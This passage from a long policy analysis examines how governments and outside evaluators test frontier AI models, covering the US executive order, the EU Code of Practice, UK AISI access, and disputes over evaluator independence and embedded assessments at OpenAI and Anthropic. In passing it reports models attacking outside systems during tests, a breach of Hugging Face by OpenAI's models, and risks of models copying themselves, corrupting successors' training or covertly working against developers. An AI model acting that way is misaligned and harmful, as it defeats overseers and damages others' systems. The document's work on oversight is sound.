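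The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get it. Officials may therefore see the model well before the public does. An earlier draft had sought 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days usually include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators, but a developer could offer less.

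The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

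The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without legislation, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. Formally, then, a developer can refuse to take part and still release its model.

### Where this leaves CAISI

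CAISI can't demand access to a model. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

As a result, the public can learn more from CAISI about some Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, than about American ones. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in an unreleased American model, the public may hear about it only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

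The executive order gives the NSA, not CAISI, the main decision in the new reviews. The agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the government's leading institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also put oversight under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors in Congress, said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

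### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and kept it private. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

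Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to officials deciding in secret which ones can go on sale (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

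The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussions.

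Some of those seven pages may well contain sensitive details, but it seems officials could still publish how long a review lasts and how a company can challenge a decision. A group of senators made a similar distinction in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked it to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law.

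### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that the government could force a developer to withdraw a model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American users lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Conner.

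The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the restriction, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" but considered it the best way to get wider access approved. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day, 13 days after the limited preview began.

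In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration had also begun deciding which organisations could use new frontier models early, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

This denial may be legally correct, but it doesn't describe what happened to GPT-5.6 very well. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI has not said that it complied out of fear, so this is an inference, but it had just watched a rival lose its best products and would have had good reason to agree to a request.

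Both left and right criticised the programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described it as involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. RANE, a risk analysis firm, worried that the restrictions would slow American developers and help their Chinese competitors.

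Some of the critics want the government to be able to block a dangerous model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself has argued for such a power. The article objects that the government acted after the release, without clear rules, against a company it had been feuding with for almost a year over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Without a published standard or test result, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted because the models were too dangerous or because the company was out of favour.

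Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety law. They are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so they fit badly when the main worry is that anyone, including an American, could misuse a model.

### The September accord and the auditors

On 29 September, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced a voluntary accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

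It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
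| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The promise of an external auditor is the most relevant to outside testing, but it could require very little. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, since the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish any work. The auditor might red team the model, or might only check that the company followed its own procedures. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could mean either.

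The companies will choose their own auditors. The published commitments don't specify what qualifications an auditor needs, how much access it should get, or who will read its report. They also don't make a release depend on what the auditor finds. A strong auditor could still do useful work, especially if the board committee sees its report, but a developer that wanted an undemanding auditor could probably find one.

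On 9 October the task force took a firmer position on security incidents, saying that developers must report those involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This would help the government learn about failures after they happen, but it does not require developers to test for them in advance.

### California and New York

State laws require developers to disclose what outside testing they have done, but don't require the testing itself. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider took part.

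New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers don't need approval from either state before releasing a model. These laws could still encourage more outside testing, because customers and journalists may ask awkward questions of a developer that has to admit it used no outside testers. Developers also risk state penalties under these laws if they make false statements about testing.

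OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would draw on these two acts and Illinois's SB 315 and replace the states' rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Other proposals would go further on testing. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security tests of frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The Congressional Research Service also lists a 2025 bill that would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment.

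### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, but allows the developers' own staff to do the work. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused in 2025.

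Signatories must normally have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each of the serious risks that the Code covers. A developer does not need outside evaluators for a risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as another model that has already been properly assessed. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

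Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could cover many releases. Developers often release small updates and can present them as no riskier than the last model, although SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra showed that a new version can unexpectedly lose some safeguards. Qualified testers are scarce, so a developer could easily have an honest reason to use the second exception. A developer that wants to avoid outside testers could also offer poor terms and report that nobody suitable applied.

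Signatories send the European Commission a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market, though in some cases they may send it shortly afterwards. The Commission sees more than the public does, but often too late to ask for changes before the launch. Signatories do not need the Commission to approve the report before they launch the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion for refusing access.

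The first major use of these powers may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests, and The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking them how they contain and test their models.

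The investigations could reveal a limit on European law. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing because it happened before the models went on sale. If they are right, the Commission has little control over dangerous experiments at a developer's offices, and its strong powers over products would come too late to stop a model from attacking other systems during development.

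### Britain's access by agreement

UK AISI has no legal right to test a model. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models since Britain set it up in 2023. This access has produced some of the best outside testing available, including the attacks that led OpenAI to change its biological safeguards. But a developer can withdraw access at any time, including at another government's request.

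In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico and Bloomberg reported the request, and a British official confirmed their reports (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also helped develop the voluntary framework. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that it had made the same request for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

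Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, and announced that only a set of American organisations could use it. It said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had not been able to test the model. Britain had no law it could use to require access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about the story. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with the model's cyber safeguards turned off, suggest that it had regained at least some of its special access, though they don't show that it can again test every new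 model before release.

The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it showed how little protection a voluntary agreement offers. The Commission could threaten to fine a developer that sold a model in Europe and refused to let it investigate, while Britain could only ask the developer or negotiate with Washington. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* had already warned that decisions about who can use frontier models were moving from open politics to national security, where the United States has the most control over American companies.

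### The case for government testers

Governments have knowledge that private testers can't get. A nuclear weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer matches classified designs, and an intelligence agency may know about attack methods that no company has seen. Unlike many private testers, governments also don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they test.

The other advantage is authority. When Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was free to ignore the advice. A government with suitable powers could require a delay, ask for better safeguards and check the result. It could also hold every developer to the same rules, which would weaken the excuse that a careful company will lose customers to less careful competitors.

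Government tests can still be unreliable despite these advantages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the US order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. UK AISI's July incident shows that even an experienced government tester can make serious mistakes. UK AISI published an account of what went wrong, but the public might never find out about a similar error in a classified programme.

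Political control is a more serious danger when the rules are secret. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who lets the Republican National Committee use a powerful new model before an election but refuses the Democrats, or who blocks one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family has invested. It has no evidence that either has happened. But the current framework would make such a decision hard to detect, and the president could cite an unfavourable test result to justify it.

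Several proposals try to keep the classified expertise while limiting this power. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would take more time and money. Because the assessors would still depend on the government for funding, it would protect better against technical errors than against political pressure.

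Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the test questions classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only if it disclosed the decision and the developer could challenge it in court. It also suggests that Congress might be able to overturn the restriction. These ideas would work well together, because a secret test can be legitimate if someone independent can check how officials used the result.

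### What room is left for civil society

The EU leaves the most room for outside evaluators. After a release, developers that have signed the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and must not retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow the Code's conditions. A university laboratory or non-profit with the right skills and security could qualify. These terms are much better than what most outsiders get with an ordinary account, but the exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

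British civil society groups have no formal right to take part in red teaming. They benefit from UK AISI's habit of publishing detailed results, and people outside government can join contests such as the one the institute ran with Gray Swan. But if a developer stops sharing models with UK AISI, these groups lose information too.

The US order gives civil society no role in the reviews. A company could hire a non-profit as its auditor under the September accord, but it doesn't have to. Independent groups have mostly tried to influence the system through lawsuits and public pressure. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that officials might have legitimate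 reasons to keep parts of it secret. Seven weeks later, the government refused to release any of it.

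## How independent are outside testers, and who controls what they publish?

Outside testers need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer also decides how long they have, often pays them, and usually reads their report before the public does. The public often can't see the evidence behind a result, so people have to judge whether the tester was free to report what it found. These ties alone don't mean that testers hide bad news.

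### What ties testers to developers

Outside testers probably depend on developers most for permission to test, because money can't replace it. A well-funded non-profit still can't test an unreleased model if the developer refuses, and a developer that disliked the non-profit's last report can invite another tester next time.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but testers may still hope to be hired again. Suppose a tester earns $300,000 for each assessment and hopes to do four a year for the same developer. It will be paid for the first assessment whatever it finds, but a critical report could cost it the other three, worth $900,000.

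In a far larger deal, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, one of its outside evaluators, at least $1 billion over five years, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). Accenture is also the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A firm of Accenture's size could survive losing about $200 million a year much more easily than a non-profit could, but it may not want to fall out with a company whose product its staff use every day.

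Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The same post lists Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem, saying that evaluators should be paid from a pooled fund or by a government but that neither source exists yet.

Other ties are personal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority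 it gives METR.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI risk. Friendships could make a tester too gentle with a company, while a shared belief that AI is very dangerous could make it too quick to see a threat. Publishing the evidence would help with both problems because readers could check the tester's conclusions.

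A developer may even want to buy its tester. OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz. Goodfire turned the offer down and is now one of OpenAI's assessors.

### What OpenAI's contracts say

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The names for the parties differ between excerpts, so the excerpts probably come from more than one contract.

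The confidentiality clause covers nearly everything a tester sees or produces, including information about OpenAI's business, products and research, the tester's own work, and the terms of the agreement. The tester can use this information only to do the job. The usual exceptions apply to information that was already public, that the tester already had, or that came legitimately from someone else.

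A separate clause lets testers use their work for research, teaching and academic publications, on three conditions. The use can't be commercial, the publication can't reveal confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must review and approve the publication in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts, but the clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds.

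The outputs of a "non-public model" are confidential, and so is any work that relied on them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released that particular version by the tester's proposed publication date. Launching one version therefore doesn't lift confidentiality from results obtained with an unreleased one. Suppose a virologist tests a helpful-only model in October, and OpenAI launches the ordinary version in November. The October results stay confidential because OpenAI never releases the helpful-only version. The virologist could ask the public version the same questions, but it might refuse to answer them.

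Another, less restrictive excerpt exempts results from confidentiality if a researcher obtained them with a publicly available version of the model and included them in a non-commercial publication, apparently even without OpenAI's approval. Other information, except trade secrets, stops being confidential two years after OpenAI disclosed it, by which time the company may have replaced the model several times.

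Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, though they must try to limit the disclosure. The excerpts contain no exception for a tester who wants to warn a government voluntarily. The rules are clearer for OpenAI's own staff. The company says its policy on raising concerns states that they may report to government agencies.

OpenAI often approves publication. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after its review. But readers can't tell how many reports OpenAI blocked, or how many findings testers left out because they expected it to object.

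### OpenAI's principles for assessors

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published a document on how it wants outside assessments to work, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document's four areas for review and seven principles. The document's priorities include independence, scientific rigour, security and clear responsibilities.

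Under the principles, a developer gets time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and may request redactions. The delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which criminals could use the day it appeared, but much less for a finding that a company's risk report was too optimistic, which wouldn't help an attacker. The right to "request" redactions also sounds weaker than the written approval in the 2025 contracts, though much depends on what happens when an assessor refuses.

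OpenAI wants assessors to focus on its safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that can be tested against evidence, and on the safety cases it builds from those claims. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants assessors to attack its safeguards, including those against biological and cyber misuse, with partial knowledge of how the safeguards work.

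Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar design, partly borrowed from auditing, in which assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's claims. Apollo warns that the work may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish much more of their evidence, so that researchers can debate what it means and develop standards. This is a good objection to relying on a pass or fail from an auditor, but a weaker one to Apollo's design, because an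 assessor could usefully report that a claim is too vague to test.

### Why assessors want to work inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with some of its staff's internal access. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model can't replace this. Internal use has its own dangers, such as a model running an unauthorised copy of itself or corrupting the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. A tester who sees only the finished model learns very little about these dangers or procedures. Apollo also worries about models that recognise when they are being tested.

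The case is strongest for risks that arise inside a company, such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It is weaker for biological risks, where the main worry is what customers could do with the released product. Testers can study that from outside if they get a helpful-only model and enough time.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's terms with developers changed considerably during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used and monitored those models. METR then wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public information METR could include in the public report.

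When METR later reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic had even more formal control. It could veto publication or redact any part, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

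Under the new arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and "employee-like" access to its internal systems. Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but METR can tell the public whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material.

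METR published the first major results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

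Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could be very valuable to a rival, and releasing them might make everyone move faster. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

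METR also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but someone who saw only the public report could easily have thought Anthropic was further from two and more certain about it, and could not have discovered the difference.

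This is fairly good evidence against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. Gyges' other objections still stand, because six people can examine only part of a large company and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company presents this pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The table compares the four assessments with METR's work at Anthropic.

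| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Catastrophic risks, including those from AI that speeds up AI research | "Employee-like", for a team of six | Its conclusions, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | METR, Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers during training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions | Mowshowitz, NPR |
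| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Some findings as the work goes on; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Mowshowitz |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information | Mowshowitz, NPR |
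| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Findings on released models only, after OpenAI has requested any redactions | Transluce |

METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That work may still make the models safer, but an assessor that mainly helps the company's researchers is a weaker check on them than one that mainly reports to the public.

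The pilot's first phase focuses on alignment and monitoring, not on persuasion or the biology and cyber safeguards in OpenAI's September document. Transluce's work includes manipulation, but it will examine OpenAI's tests of how models behave rather than measure whether models change people's minds. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. This improves on the contract excerpts from 2025, which treated the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

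Apollo has a harder time publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain what it couldn't conclude as a result. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a published refusal would at least look suspicious. But employees may know about failures that nobody wrote down, and Apollo could struggle to prove those independently.

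Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

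If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that doesn't work. The committee also receives the unredacted report. It has some power to act on the findings, but it isn't an outside arbitrator because it belongs to OpenAI's governing foundation.

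The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public will not learn how it behaved. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks start during internal use, these models most need public scrutiny.

Transluce also expects to negotiate a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, at about the time it finishes this one, so it will be writing its report while it wants OpenAI to agree to the next one. Refusing payment doesn't solve this problem, but Transluce's promise to disclose refusals of access may make it harder for OpenAI to quietly deny it access in response to an unwelcome report.

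### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access, desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Anthropic had just made a similar commitment. Ten days later OpenAI said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work.

Many safety researchers think the November pilot falls far short of the September promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees matter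 because employees can point out what assessors are missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Ahmad said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

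In its reply, OpenAI makes a fair case for starting with a pilot but doesn't show that the pilot matches Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, then accepted less access seven weeks later. Mowshowitz seems right that the pilot is valuable, that nobody forced OpenAI to run it, and that it doesn't meet the promise.

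### The dismissed researchers

By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety employees accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded assessments. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. After the company announced its pilot, Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

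NPR's November report doesn't include OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. The company's general policy distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Employees can report to government agencies or complain anonymously through a hotline, but METR is not a government agency. OpenAI could therefore argue that staff had permitted ways to raise a concern and no right to choose another. But someone whose job included helping outside investigators may have found it hard to know exactly what was permitted. An outsider can't settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share.

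OpenAI may have had a valid complaint about confidentiality, and the researchers may also have been right that it was weakening its promise. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with assessors, even in conversations that OpenAI allows. An approved list tells employees whom they can talk to, but it also lets managers leave out the people most likely to criticise them. OpenAI could instead let all staff speak freely to assessors about any subject within the assessment, and protect its secrets when it reviews the report.

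### Which remedies would help?

More than 100 people have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking developers for stronger terms for evaluators. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and several employees of testing organisations, who have an interest in better terms. The signatories call for full editorial control, secure funding, protection from retaliation, and the same access senior staff have when assessing risks. They also say evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they evaluate, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

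Pooled funding would make testers less dependent on a single client for income. If one developer provides a tester's entire budget of $5 million a year, that developer can threaten all of it. If ten developers each pay $500,000 a year into a fund instead, each can threaten only a tenth, and not even that if the fund collects the money in advance. But a fund can't give testers access to a model. Its managers would also need to be independent of the companies that pay into it, particularly if all ten would prefer gentler tests.

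A third party that assigned testers could stop developers from rewarding a friendly tester by choosing it again. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has a limited form of this power because it can demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Assignment would work across the industry only if developers had to give access to whichever testers the third party chose. It would also be difficult while so few groups can do the work. If only two teams were qualified to test a model's biological abilities and one had a conflict of interest, the third party would have to assign the other.

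Accreditation could set minimum standards for skill, security and independence, which would make it harder for a company to meet its promises under the White House accord by using an undemanding auditor. Constantin contrasts Anthropic's deal with European product safety checks, which rely on bodies with no commercial stake in the product. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is a starting point, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. But expensive requirements could exclude small groups and leave the work to large consulting firms, which are more likely to sell the developers other services. Accreditation also can't make a developer show an assessor the right evidence.

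A right to publish is the easiest remedy to introduce, because a developer can write it into the next contract. The letter proposes allowing redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, and limiting how long the review can take. These limits would stop a developer from withholding a conclusion because it is embarrassing, but much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment might still count as intellectual property.

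The letter's proposal to embed several evaluation groups may help more when evidence has to stay secret. Each group could examine the same material and say publicly where it disagreed with the others. If METR and a second group with different funders and a separate office had read the same evidence and reached the same conclusion about Anthropic, the redactions would have mattered less.
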